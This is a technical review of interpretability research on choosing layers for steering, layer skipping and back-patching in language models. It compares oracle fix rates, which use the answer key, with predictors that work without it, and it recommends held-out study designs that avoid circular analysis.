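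A predictor can miss the best three layers and still choose three that work almost as well. Choosing the three layers with the largest individual effects on a question, which still requires the answer key, gave 93% to 100% of the oracle's gain for Llama, depending on the trait, and 68% to 98% for Aya. In the middle of both networks, where steering has most of its effect, the vectors at different layers point in similar directions, so one layer can often substitute for its neighbour.

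### What the fixed set breaks

Nelwan and Wicaksono also counted how many generated answers each method corrected and how many it broke, over 2,400 test cases (100 questions for each combination of trait, model and one of two strength schedules). The fixed set here is the one with the largest average effect.

| Layers steered | Oracle: fixed | Oracle: broken | Fixed set: fixed | Fixed set: broken | Fixed set: net |
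|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 0 | 140 | 12 | +128 |
| 2 | 206 | 0 | 201 | 35 | +166 |
| 3 | 233 | 0 | 223 | 96 | +127 |
| 4 | 238 | 10 | 227 | 189 | +38 |
| 5 | 241 | 11 | 228 | 249 | −21 |

With three layers, the oracle corrects only slightly more wrong answers than the fixed set (233 versus 223). Nearly all of its advantage comes from never making a correct answer wrong, and this would not show up in a study that tests only questions the model first got wrong. With five layers, the fixed set corrects 228 answers but makes 249 correct ones wrong, so steering slightly lowers the model's accuracy.

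The exhaustive search covers up to three layers. The rows for four and five layers come from an approximate search that optimised a pooled score, which explains the few correct answers it broke. In the exhaustive search, the oracle could protect a correct answer by choosing layers where steering does almost nothing. Even on questions with room for improvement, 33% of its choices for Llama and 61% for Aya included one of the three lowest layers, whose effect was close to zero.

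The number of layers in the fixed set also matters. Two layers give a net gain of 166, and adding a third produces 22 more fixes but 61 more breaks. Choosing by fix counts alone would mean using five layers, the worst option in the table.

Steering the fixed set of three layers lowered the probability of the target answer in 95.5% of the 419 cases where the target was "No" and the model gave it at least 99% probability before steering. About one in eight of these answers flipped to "Yes". A method that left very confident answers alone would have avoided those flips without needing the answer key.

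The full recipe decides how many layers to steer for each question without being given the target answer. A second classifier predicts that answer from the prompt. The recipe then adds layers one at a time, in the predictor's order, and checks whether each addition makes the predicted answer more likely. It stops when the gain levels off or when the model assigns too little probability to "Yes" and "No" combined. On average, it steered 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. It broke about one answer in a hundred for the worst-affected traits and none for most traits.

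Over all test questions, including those with no room to improve, the recipe raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 16 points for Llama and 3 points for Aya. It also damaged the text less. Nelwan and Wicaksono asked the models to explain their answers and measured how improbable the explanations were under another language model. On Llama's questions about creating allies, the fixed set produced nonsensical explanations once it steered four layers. The recipe still produced three such failures, compared with five when always steering the predictor's top three layers.

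In 155 of the 206 cases where the model leaned strongly against the target, no method flipped the answer, not even the exhaustive oracle. If the 4,960 triples had acted like random guesses between "Yes" and "No", at least one would have succeeded on practically every question. This oracle was therefore limited by what the vectors could do at their preset strengths. A search over unlimited strengths would probably have flipped many of the 155.

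### Layers borrowed from another question

In a version of the borrowed-setting control, Nelwan and Wicaksono applied the oracle's triple for one question to another question about the same trait with the same target answer. The borrowed layers kept about 89% of the oracle's gain for Llama and 66% for Aya, averaged over many random pairings and trait by trait as before.

These figures are close to the predictor's 93% and 65%. Most of the predictor's performance could therefore come from knowing whether the target is "Yes" or "No" and reusing layers that worked for other questions with that target. When the borrowed layers came from a question with the opposite target, the gain fell sharply. In Llama, it fell from 30 points to 13 for the trait about maximising one's impact on the world.

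In the control, a question's own layers could not have done worse than borrowed ones, because the oracle picks the best of all 4,960 triples for each question and the borrowed triple is one of them. Only the size of the difference is informative, and it ranges from 1.8 to 9.8 points. The authors, however, note that a question's own layers beat borrowed ones for all six traits in both models, and take this as evidence that the oracle's advantage is more than a product of searching through many options.

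The target answer matters so much because the steering vectors are imperfect, so choosing layers for each question is partly choosing which word to push. A vector for conscientiousness should push the model towards "Yes" on tidy statements and "No" on irresponsible ones, but the fixed set of layers favoured "Yes". For Llama, wherever the fixed set harmed questions with the target "No", it helped those with the target "Yes" by roughly 10 to 19 points.

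Other results on the same six traits support this reading. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) tested rules that choose fixed layers without trial runs, with random layers as a baseline. Their own rule scores a layer by the spread of the individual differences used to compute its steering vector. In Llama-3-8B, with three layers steered at once, the average probabilities of the target answer were as follows:

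| Choice of three layers | Probability of the target answer |
|---|---|
| No steering | 77.6% |
| Random | 85.8% |
| Spread of the differences | 85.9% |
| LayerNavigator | 86.4% |

On the same model, Nelwan and Wicaksono's predictor, which could tell the questions apart, reached about 94%, eight points above random layers. Two carefully designed rules gained less than a point over random layers. The studies are comparable here because their figures for LayerNavigator agree to within 0.1 points. The fixed choice mattered much more in Qwen2.5-3B, where the four rules that Nguyen and colleagues tested averaged between 56% and 80%, compared with 64% without steering. So random layers are not a safe default, and a poor fixed choice can be worse than not steering.

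### When the prompt gives away the answer

A human reader can usually tell from the statement which answer shows the trait, and so can a simple classifier. The classifier in Nelwan and Wicaksono's recipe uses the same 25 numbers as the layer predictor, and the target it inferred differed from the answer key in only 82 of 2,400 cases (3.4%). The layer predictor doesn't receive this inferred target, but it was trained on effects that depend on the target, so it probably learned to use the same cue.

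Using the desired behavior to choose the layer or strength is legitimate for steering. Someone who wants a model to behave conscientiously knows what conscientious answers look like, and the edit is meant to change what the model says and how it explains itself. The method can also be deployed on new questions, since it doesn't need an answer key for them.

But the result doesn't carry over to repairing factual errors. To infer the target for "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", the classifier would have to know the answer. If it were right 96.6% of the time on questions that the model often got wrong, it would be simpler to print the classifier's answer and skip the steering. The persona study shows how well a selector can do when the desired answer is easy to infer but it is hard to get the model to give it. In a repair study, inferring the answer is usually the harder part.

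Nelwan and Wicaksono trained and tested a separate predictor for each trait, and they didn't test whether a predictor trained on some traits works on others. So even among persona questions, the 93% was measured on new statements about the trait the predictor was trained on.

### One layer for each prompt

The predictor in the persona study extends a single-layer predictor by Gadgil and colleagues. Gadgil and colleagues measured steerability, the slope Tan and colleagues used to describe how quickly the margin between two answers changes with strength. Across 13 behaviour datasets, using the best layer for each input instead of the best fixed layer raised the average slope by 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

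Their selector is a small network that reads an embedding of the prompt. They trained it on 40% of each dataset, labelling each prompt with the layer that had the steepest slope, and tested it on another 50%. They then added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the test prompts, without retraining the network. The table gives the improvement over the fixed layer when the steering vector is the usual average difference.

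| Model | Oracle layer | Predicted layer, same kind of prompt | Predicted layer, altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 55% | 19% | 14% to 47% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 86% | 12% | 12% to 29% |

On familiar prompts, the predictor achieved roughly a third of the oracle's improvement for Llama and a seventh for Qwen. The larger percentages on altered prompts show that its advantage over a fixed layer persisted when the wording changed, which would be unlikely if the network had only memorised quirks of the training prompts. They don't show that it came closer to the oracle there, since the best possible slope may have changed too.

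The predictor also reduced the number of inputs that moved the wrong way. For Llama, the share that moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85%. Gadgil and colleagues describe the predictor's accuracy at naming the best layer as only moderate, but point out that the second- or third-best layer can still beat the fixed one.

The choice of measure probably explains part of the difference from the persona study. A probability can't exceed 100%, so several triples may all bring a question close to that limit, and choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Because a slope has no upper limit, the oracle's score includes the full size of an unusually steep response at one layer. A predictor that picks a good layer but not the best one will score lower on slope, even if it would change just as many answers.

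Gadgil and colleagues also tested truthfulness, which is closer to factual repair. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the same kind of steering vector. When the layer was chosen for each prompt, the share of examples that moved towards the truthful response rose from 63.8% to 64.7% for Llama and from 62.3% to 66.6% for Qwen. The confidence intervals overlap for both models, so choosing the layer this way may still help with truthfulness, but the evidence is much weaker than for personality traits.

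### Predicted layer sequences for mathematics

The search for altered layer sequences gives the starkest comparison. In their 2026 follow-up, Li and colleagues used successful sequences from that search to train a predictor called PoLar (program-of-layers). PoLar takes an embedding of the question as input, divides the model's layers into blocks of up to four, and selects whether to skip, keep or repeat each block. It does this before the model runs, without using the model's answer or the answer key.

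The authors trained PoLar on 4,130 DART-Math questions and tested it on 1,651 others. PoLar also ranks alternative sequences, so they report two scores: the share of questions its top-ranked sequence answers correctly, and the share that at least one of its top five answers correctly. The second score again requires the answer key to choose among the sequences. The averages below weight the five difficulty levels equally.

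| Model | Search with the key | PoLar, top choice | PoLar, any of five | Unedited model, any of five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 27.8 → 67.8% | 33.0 → 35.2% | 51.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.9 → 51.8% | 25.1 → 32.1% | 44.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.9 → 65.0% | 6.7 → 20.0% | 32.4% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.2 → 68.8% | 26.8 → 32.5% | 47.0% | 32.3% |

The search and the predictor's test started from different accuracies, so only the changes within each experiment are comparable. The search raised accuracy by 30 to 55 points, and PoLar's top choice raised it by 2 to 13. The search removed 38% to 61% of the models' errors, while the top choice removed 3% to 14%, net of any correct answers it made wrong.

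For LLaMA 3.2 3B, the published percentages correspond to about 35 more correct answers out of 1,651. The paper highlights a larger gain of 5.7 points on the easiest level, but this compares PoLar with randomly sampled answers. Greedy decoding is the more natural baseline for a single attempt, and it was more accurate than random sampling on that level. PoLar beat greedy decoding by 3.5 points there, or about five questions.

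Most of the apparent gain comes from allowing five attempts. LLaMA's accuracy rises by 2 points with PoLar's top choice and by another 16 when the answer key is used to pick among the top five. PoLar's five sequences beat five sampled answers in every row, so they offer a more useful variety of attempts. That would help when answers can be checked without the key, for example by a program that tests a proposed solution. Without such a check, a user gets the accuracy of the top choice.

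### How much of PoLar's gain is formatting?

Much of PoLar's largest gain, 13 points for Qwen2.5 3B, could come from sequences that merely helped the model box its answers, since Westerhoff and colleagues found that the original prompt kept it from doing so. Their worked example alone brought the unedited model to 22.6%, while PoLar's top choice brought it to 20.0% with the original prompt, though the two results come from different question sets.

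The tests outside mathematics raise a similar suspicion. Li and colleagues applied PoLar, trained only on DART-Math, to 13 subject areas of MMLU-Pro and two sets of arithmetic word problems, including ASDiv. They also ran existing methods that remove layers to save computation. ShortGPT deletes the same layers for every question, and MindSkip decides which ones to skip as the model runs. These are the results for LLaMA 3.2 3B.

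| Method | ASDiv | MMLU-Pro, average of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.4% | 25.6% |
| ShortGPT | 2.3% | 32.1% |
| MindSkip | 9.0% | 44.7% |
| PoLar, top choice | 81.4% | 44.5% |

MindSkip matched PoLar on MMLU-Pro, a set of university-level exam questions, even though it almost destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic. Even deleting layers outright improved the MMLU-Pro score. These deletions are unlikely to have made the model more knowledgeable. More likely, the unedited model scored low because of a problem with the prompt or the scoring that many kinds of disruption can fix. PoLar's 19-point gain on MMLU-Pro is therefore weak evidence that it chose good sequences for individual questions. Its 3-point gain on ASDiv, where the other two methods failed badly, is better evidence that it does something useful.

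PoLar is useful regardless of where its gains come from. It adds less than 1% to the time of a normal run, and many of its sequences use fewer layers, which cut total running time on Qwen1.5-MoE by 17% on the easiest questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 5.7 points, much less than the 30 points that the search gained on the same model.

### The same comparison for Dr.LLM

Dr.LLM (Heakl and colleagues, 2025) also learned from the results of a search that used the answer key. It decides whether to skip, run or repeat each layer as the model reaches it, so its choices can depend on the current hidden states. Li and colleagues ran it on the same DART-Math test.

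| Model | Unedited | Dr.LLM, top choice | Dr.LLM, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 33.0% | 27.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 25.1% | 21.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.8% | 11.0% | 26.5% |

In this test, Dr.LLM's top choice made all four models worse on average. But when a question counted as correct if any of five attempts was right, three of the models scored 8 to 13 points higher than the unedited model did with a single attempt. The same predictor can therefore look harmful or helpful depending on whether the answer key is used to choose among its outputs.

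The figures come from the developers of a competing method, so they may not be a fair measure of Dr.LLM. With Qwen3 8B, Dr.LLM's top choice solved 5.0% of the easiest questions and 26.1% of those one level harder, while the unedited model solved 57.4% and 30.6%. This pattern suggests that training went wrong at the easiest level. The results still show that a predictor trained on the results of a successful search can fail.

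### Two-step questions

Back-patching has no comparable table, because Biran and colleagues left open how to choose the layers. *Back Attention* avoids this choice by using the same trained connection from higher layers to lower ones on every question, so it doesn't need the correct answer to a new question.

However, such a mechanism can't show how many of the original back-patching fixes could be found without the answer key, because its trained weights may learn to do something that copying a state from one layer to another can't. Success would support the idea that earlier access to late states is useful, but it wouldn't show whether anyone could have picked the right pair of layers for a given question without knowing the answer.

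Jan and colleagues' classifier is closer to a selector that could be used in practice. It gains about 5 points on MuSiQue, far less than one might expect from the oracle fix rates for back-patching. But the two studies used different questions and models, so the difference is only a rough indication of how much the answer key helped.

### What a selector has to know

The persona and mathematics predictors are quite similar. Both use a small network that takes an embedding of the question and learns from settings that worked on other questions. Their results differ mainly because a statement about tidiness gives away its target answer, which many triples of layers will then produce, while a mathematics problem doesn't give away its solution. An embedding that captured the problem's topic and wording would be little help in predicting which of thousands of layer sequences happens to produce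 the right number.

When edits succeed by luck, choosing the right setting is at least as hard as answering the question. Suppose each setting produces a fixed answer whatever the question, like the skipped layers that made Qwen3-8B answer C. A selector that picks the right setting 80% of the time has then predicted the right answer 80% of the time, and the edited model has contributed nothing.

A selector's task could be much easier when the edit draws on the model's own knowledge. Suppose a model fails on many two-step questions, such as who the wife of a song's singer is, because it identifies the singer too late. The selector then has to detect that kind of failure, which it can do without access to the answer. If most failures are of this kind and occur at similar depths, a single fixed pair of layers might be enough.

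The small gains in mathematics are consistent with many of the searched fixes being lucky, but they don't prove that they were. PoLar was trained on only a few thousand questions and did not use the model's hidden states, which might reveal how a particular answer is going wrong. A selector that used them could do better, although Dr.LLM's results show that access to them alone is not enough.

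## What does the existence of a correcting setting show about the model?

Anyone who wants to repair answers needs a way to pick the right setting. Biran and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why models fail on two-step questions, and for that purpose it might be enough that a working pair of layers exists. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", their argument runs as follows:

1. The model identifies John Lennon too late, so only the later layers can work on the second step.
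2. Those layers lack the fact that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono, although earlier layers hold it.
3. Back-patching returns a late state to the earlier layers, which then supply the fact.
4. A back-patch that produces "Yoko Ono" therefore supports the diagnosis that the model identified Lennon too late.

Biran and colleagues write in one place that failures "could be" due to late identification, and in their abstract that the later layers "indeed sometimes lack the needed functionality". The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) presents their diagnosis as a discovery that many failures "stem from delayed resolution of the first hop".

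### Does the model identify Lennon too late?

The intermediate answer became readable later in failures than in successes in only four of the six models, and even in those four, most of the layers came after that point. The models therefore weren't short of layers, and the argument depends on which facts the remaining layers hold.

A separate experiment on when information passes from "Imagine" to the final token, "is", provides better evidence. It stopped "is" from reading "Imagine" across seven neighbouring layers at a time to test whether the output changed, and combined this with two ways of detecting Lennon at the final token. The table compares the average layer at which Lennon (or the equivalent) became readable at "Imagine" with the average layer at which information first passed to "is".

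| Model | Right answers: readable | Right answers: passed on | Wrong answers: readable | Wrong answers: passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 12.8 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 15.5 | 7.4 | 17.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.1 | 29.2 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 11.2 | 6.3 | 9.3 |

When the models answered correctly, information always moved from "Imagine" to the final token after Lennon became readable. In the failures of three models, it moved before, as it would if the models identified the performer too late. But the two groups were scored differently. For right answers, blocking counted as having an effect only if it made the answer wrong, while for wrong answers any change in the text counted. The looser rule would detect an effect at earlier layers even if nothing else differed.

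Some failures may involve an intermediate answer that never forms. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models could combine the steps in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. The models also formed a representation of the intermediate answer more often on the kinds of question they handled well. A shortage of layers doesn't obviously explain such a large difference. To explain it, the late-identification account would have to add that models retrieve years more slowly, or store facts about years in earlier layers.

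### Do the later layers lack the fact?

Biran and colleagues infer from the layers' different functions that the later ones lack the needed facts, but they don't measure this directly. When their models answered correctly, the second step took place in the middle and upper layers, so those layers hold many of the facts that second steps require. The claim must be that these layers lack the particular facts needed for the failed questions.

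In 33% to 65% of failures, depending on the model, the right answer was already decodable from the final token. If the model had computed "Yoko Ono" but didn't output it, a missing fact can't explain the failure. However, the decoding method may have completed the second step itself, much as a back-patch might, because it inserts the state into another prompt at every layer, including early ones.

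In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned made-up facts through extra training. They failed to combine two made-up facts but could combine a made-up fact with a natural one. The number of layers is the same in both cases, so how a model learned a fact seems to matter. This is consistent with some facts being stored in layers where the second step can't use them, but it doesn't show which layers hold them.

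To measure the deadline for each fact, researchers could take the one-step prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is", replace the name's states in the early layers with those of a neutral word, and restore the real state at layer ℓ. The deadline D is the last layer at which restoring the name still leads to "Yoko Ono". If R is the layer at which Lennon becomes readable in the two-step question, the diagnosis requires R > D.

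Suppose R = 12 and D = 9 in a 32-layer model. Back-patches should work if they take a state from layer 12 or above and insert it at layer 9 or below, which covers 189 of the 496 layer pairs. A state from just below layer 12 might also work, by giving the model a head start. If such a region were marked out for each question before any patching, and most successes fell inside it, that would strongly support the diagnosis. A question that the model answers wrongly even though R is well below D would count against it, even if some back-patch fixed the answer.

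### What one success among hundreds is worth

A single success shows that a working back-patch exists, however long the search took, just as a single counterexample refutes a general claim. Each success is a real finding because the model's own weights and states produced the right answer without anyone supplying Lennon's name.

The search matters when a success is used as evidence about a cause. Suppose late identification causes half of all failures, and 90% of these have at least one working pair. For the other half, suppose each patch has a 0.5% chance of working by accident and the grid amounts to 100 independent attempts. Then 39% of these failures will also have at least one working pair. Finding a working pair therefore raises the probability of late identification from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.39), or about 70%.

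Suppose the researchers fix one pair in advance, and it corrects 30% of the late failures and 0.5% of the others. A success with that pair raises the probability that the failure is a late one to 98%. The numbers are invented, but the comparison holds whenever accidental successes are rare for one attempt and common over the whole grid.

Li and colleagues' layer searches show why the accidental rate can't simply be assumed to be small. For back-patching, nobody has published it.

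### Where the successful pairs lie

The best argument for the diagnosis is the pattern in the heat maps. Successes cluster at low source layers for "Imagine" and at patches from high to low layers for "is". The maps include every successful pair, so these clusters could not have come from checking answers to pick one winner per question.

But a cluster supports the diagnosis only if arbitrary edits would succeed in different places. Patches into the high layers of "Imagine" should fail under almost any explanation, because "is" has already received the information it needs from that word. At "is", moving a state from a high layer to a low one adds the most processing and probably changes the state the most. Successes would therefore also cluster there if any extra processing or any large disturbance helped.

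The pattern at "Imagine" is harder to explain in those ways, since both would favour high source layers, and low ones succeeded more often. The pattern still isn't decisive, because states from high layers may be in a form that early layers can't use. Low source layers would then succeed more often whatever had caused the failure.

Totals by region should also be corrected for the number of pairs in each region. In a 40-layer model, 44% of pairs have a target in the lowest quarter of the layers and 6% have one in the highest. If every pair worked equally often, the lowest quarter would still have seven or eight times as many successes as the highest. A second heat map, made with the same pairs of layers but with states from unrelated questions, would be a suitable baseline.

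### A disturbance that dislodges the wrong answer

A back-patch might only move the wrong name out of first place, so that the runner-up, Yoko Ono, becomes the top answer. This is quite plausible, because the right answer was decodable in many of the failures.

Random edits of the same size would test part of this explanation, but a patch from a different song would be more informative. Researchers could insert a state from the title of a Paul McCartney song into the question about "Imagine", using a pair of layers that had worked on other questions. If the patch supplies the performer's identity, the answer should change to McCartney's wife. If it only disturbs the model, there is no reason to expect her name, and Yoko Ono should appear about as often as with the state from "Imagine".

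The two explanations also differ on which questions a patch should fix. If the disturbance explanation is right, success should depend mainly on how probable the right answer was before the patch. If the late identification explanation is right, then among questions with similar starting probabilities, patches should work more often when the state encodes the performer.

### Stronger recall in the early layers

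Liu and colleagues reject the assumption that models work through the steps of a question in strict order. They used MQuAKE, a collection of questions with two to four steps, and recorded the earliest layer at which they could decode each entity. If a model must find the first intermediate answer before anything that depends on it, that answer should become decodable at the question's subject (such as "Imagine") in an earlier layer than the final answer does at the last token. They call the opposite order, in which the final answer becomes decodable in the earlier layer, layer-order inversion.

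These results are for questions where Llama 3 8B answered both the question and each of its separate steps correctly. The last column covers only the questions for which both entities could be decoded.

| Steps | First intermediate answer, average layer | Final answer, average layer | Questions with the final answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% of 258 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% of 185 |
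| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% of 116 |

The averages are reversed only for four-step questions. To remove random matches, Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of decoded texts most similar to the question, and the four-step gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the averages followed the expected order at all three lengths. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the averages aren't reversed for two-step questions, so these averages don't contradict Biran and colleagues.

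The results for single questions are a greater challenge, since more than a third of the two-step questions were inverted. But the earliest readable layer is the first success in a series of noisy attempts, so it has a similar problem to an oracle fix rate. Liu and colleagues note that states from shallow layers can produce random text that happens to name a common country or city. One such match is enough to make a final answer look early. It would help to know how often an unrelated entity of the same type, such as another country, appears just as early.

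The samples also differ. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from a shortened prompt, while Liu and colleagues sorted questions only by whether the model got the whole and its parts right. Some inversions may therefore come from questions that the model answers by association. Their theory allows for this. They write the probability of the answer e to a question x as a sum over possible routes π:

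P(e | x) = Σ_π P(π | x) · P(e | π, x)

A model can answer a multi-step question step by step, or it can retrieve the answer directly from the wording of the question without first identifying the intermediate entities. In this theory, the shallow layers retrieve many loosely relevant facts, and attention in the deeper layers extracts the answer. A model that can answer each step separately can still fail on the whole question, either because its shallow layers retrieve too little about the later steps or because its deeper layers don't pick out the answer strongly enough.

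Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching works because a late state strengthens recall in the shallow layers. This explanation doesn't require the later layers to lack any facts or the model to have identified Lennon late. It is their interpretation of existing results, and they did not run back-patching themselves.

They did test whether shallow recall affects the answer. They added noise to the subject, recorded the resulting states, inserted these one at a time into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The shallow states of the last few tokens mattered more than those of the subject in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3 8B. Biran and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and not GPT-J, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker in the model that both studies used.

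To separate the two accounts, researchers could take a late state and remove the information that identifies Lennon before patching it. If the repair requires Lennon as an intermediate step, it should fail. If the late state also helps the model recall Yoko Ono directly, some repairs should still work. A control that removes an equal amount of unrelated information would show whether removing information of any kind causes repairs to fail.

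### Gains that need no choice of layer

Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between a question and its answer. In a 2026 post, Ryan Greenblatt tested them on two- and three-step questions that models had to answer without written reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that inserting the numbers from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

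Brauer and colleagues found smaller gains on two-step questions, such as what the last letter is in the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. Accuracy rose from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2, both large open models. Every question in a test got the same filler, rather than one chosen by checking the answer, so the gains are net of any right answers that the filler made wrong.

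Filler adds positions at which the model can compute, but it doesn't add layers. A state at layer 20 of one token can affect later tokens only from layer 21 onwards, so filler can't carry a late result back to the early layers. Back-patching can, and so can written reasoning, because each word the model writes is fed back in at the first layer. The gains from filler therefore show that some failures on multi-step questions can be corrected without returning a late state to the early layers.

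This doesn't refute late identification, because extra positions might help a model finish the first step at a lower layer, leaving more layers for the second. One could test this by measuring whether filler lowers the layer at which the intermediate answer becomes readable, or by checking whether filler and back-patching fix the same questions.

Brauer and colleagues also looked at what goes wrong when filler doesn't help. One task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements. In DeepSeek V3's wrong answers, both numbers were readable at the filler positions, but their sum was missing. Addition is a different operation from looking up Lennon's wife, but the example shows that a model can retrieve everything it needs and still fail at the last step.

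Even a gain across all questions need not come from extra computation on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave Qwen3-235B four-digit multiplications with no worked examples. Some fillers still helped when the filler tokens could not attend to any preceding text, including the question. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention or treated positions in the text.

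Average accuracy also doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. On the atomic-number task, filler corrected about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers, but accuracy rose by only three points, from 21% to 24%, so filler must also have turned roughly 6% of answers from right to wrong. Running out of layers might explain the corrections, but not the new errors.

### Extra depth of any kind

Perhaps the extra processing that a back-patch adds helps regardless of whether the model identified Lennon late or which layers hold the second fact. One test would compare patches that add the same number of layers but start from different layers, such as 10 to 5, 15 to 10 and 20 to 15. If only the extra processing matters, these patches should work about equally well as long as enough layers remain to finish the answer. If the original account is right, success should drop sharply once the target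 layer is above the layers that hold the second fact.

Looped transformers are a related comparison because they run a state through the same layers more than once on every question. Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this design. In an informal test, Subramani gave 24 prompts, most of which required several steps, to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and told them to answer without reasoning. One prompt required identifying the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, counting the letters in his surname and naming the element with that atomic number. Astra answered it correctly in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30%. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

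Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, and Biran and colleagues give a similar explanation for back-patching. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also describes much higher performance on tasks that need a series of steps, including multi-step look-up. However, looping may be only one of many differences between Astra and Sol. Raschka points out that ordinary layers also add hidden computation, and that a larger model could also need less written reasoning.

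A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same data and apply the same number of layers to each state, counting repeats. One model would reuse its early layers, and the other would have extra layers with their own weights. If extra depth is enough, the two should do about equally well on two-step questions after accounting for the second model's extra weights. If reusing layers helped mainly on questions whose second fact the model stores early, that would favour Biran and colleagues' account.

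## How should such a study be designed and reported?

A rerun of the back-patching experiment could use the same patches. The researchers would need to change which questions they use to choose a pair of layers, which questions they use to measure its success, and which rates they publish. LLaMA 2 7B, for example, failed 351 questions and answered 388 correctly, and it has 496 possible pairs of layers. Trying every pair on all 739 questions would take about 367,000 short generations at each token position.

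### Splitting the questions

The researchers divide the questions into a development set and a test set. On the development set, they can check answers as often as they like to compare combinations of layer and strength and to train a selector. They run the test set once, after fixing every choice.

A random split would let information leak between the parts, because several questions can share a bridge entity. If "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" is in the development part and "The spouse of the performer of Jealous Guy is" is in the test part, a selector could succeed by memorising which pair works for John Lennon's wife. It could also memorise which pair works for a relation, since a pair that suits questions about spouses may not suit questions about birthplaces. Splitting by both entity and relation gives four blocks.

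| | Development relations | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| Development entities | Choose the pair, train the selector | Test on new relations |
| New entities | Test on new entities | Test on both |

If the failures are split evenly each way, a block would have only about 88 of the 351. A fix rate of 20% measured on 88 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the rerun needs more questions. More are probably available, because Biran and colleagues capped the failures at 50 per type of bridge entity, and 70,625 questions had passed their shortcut filter for this model. Testing one fixed pair takes one generation per question instead of 496, so a large test part takes little compute. Only the random and oracle rates need every pair, and a random sample of the test questions is enough for those.

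The development part should include questions the model already answers correctly, so that researchers can choose the pair with the best net effect. Because Biran and colleagues capped the size of both groups, the proportions in their samples don't reflect the model's accuracy on all questions. Running the chosen pair on a random sample of all the test questions would give the net change directly.

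### The best of 496 pairs

When a study uses the test questions to pick one fixed pair from 496 candidates, the winner's score will usually be partly due to luck, even though the same pair is used for every question.

Suppose every pair has a true fix rate of 5%. On 351 questions, a pair corrects 17.6 on average, with a standard deviation of √(351 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.1. If the pairs succeed independently of each other, the best of the 496 will correct about 31 questions on average, an apparent fix rate of 8.9%. (A normal approximation puts the best pair three standard deviations above the mean, at 8.5%, which is lower because the binomial distribution has a slightly longer upper tail.) On new questions, the same pair would correct 5% on average.

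Neighbouring pairs tend to succeed on the same questions, which reduces the bias. If the pairs formed 62 groups of eight that always succeeded or failed together, the best pair would appear to fix 7.9% of the questions. A smaller sample increases the bias. With 88 questions and 496 independent pairs, the best pair would appear to fix about 13%.

Real pairs of layer and strength differ in how well they work, so the pair that scores best on the development part probably owes its score partly to being better than average and partly to chance. Scoring that pair on the test part removes the advantage it got from chance, however large that was.

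### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem on a larger scale. A brain scan typically records activity in around 100,000 small volumes, called voxels, and researchers often select the most responsive ones for closer study. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", or using the same data both to select something and to analyse it.

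They demonstrated the danger with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They selected voxels using all the scanning runs, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified which judgement a person was making more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

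When they selected the voxels independently of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy also fell to chance for the type of judgement, but for the category of object it fell to about 75% and stayed significant. The original analysis had made the spurious effect of judgement type look as strong as the real effect of object category.

The classifier in this example had separate training and test runs, and the leak came from an earlier step. The same mistake could occur in a back-patching study if researchers train the selector on the development part but choose the token position or layer range after looking at all the questions.

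Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%) and could not tell for another 20. They didn't conclude that these papers' main claims were wrong, because some distortions may have been small and some claims may not have depended on the circular analysis.

Using an oracle fix rate to estimate performance on new questions is circular in the same way, because the study uses one answer both to choose the setting and to score it.

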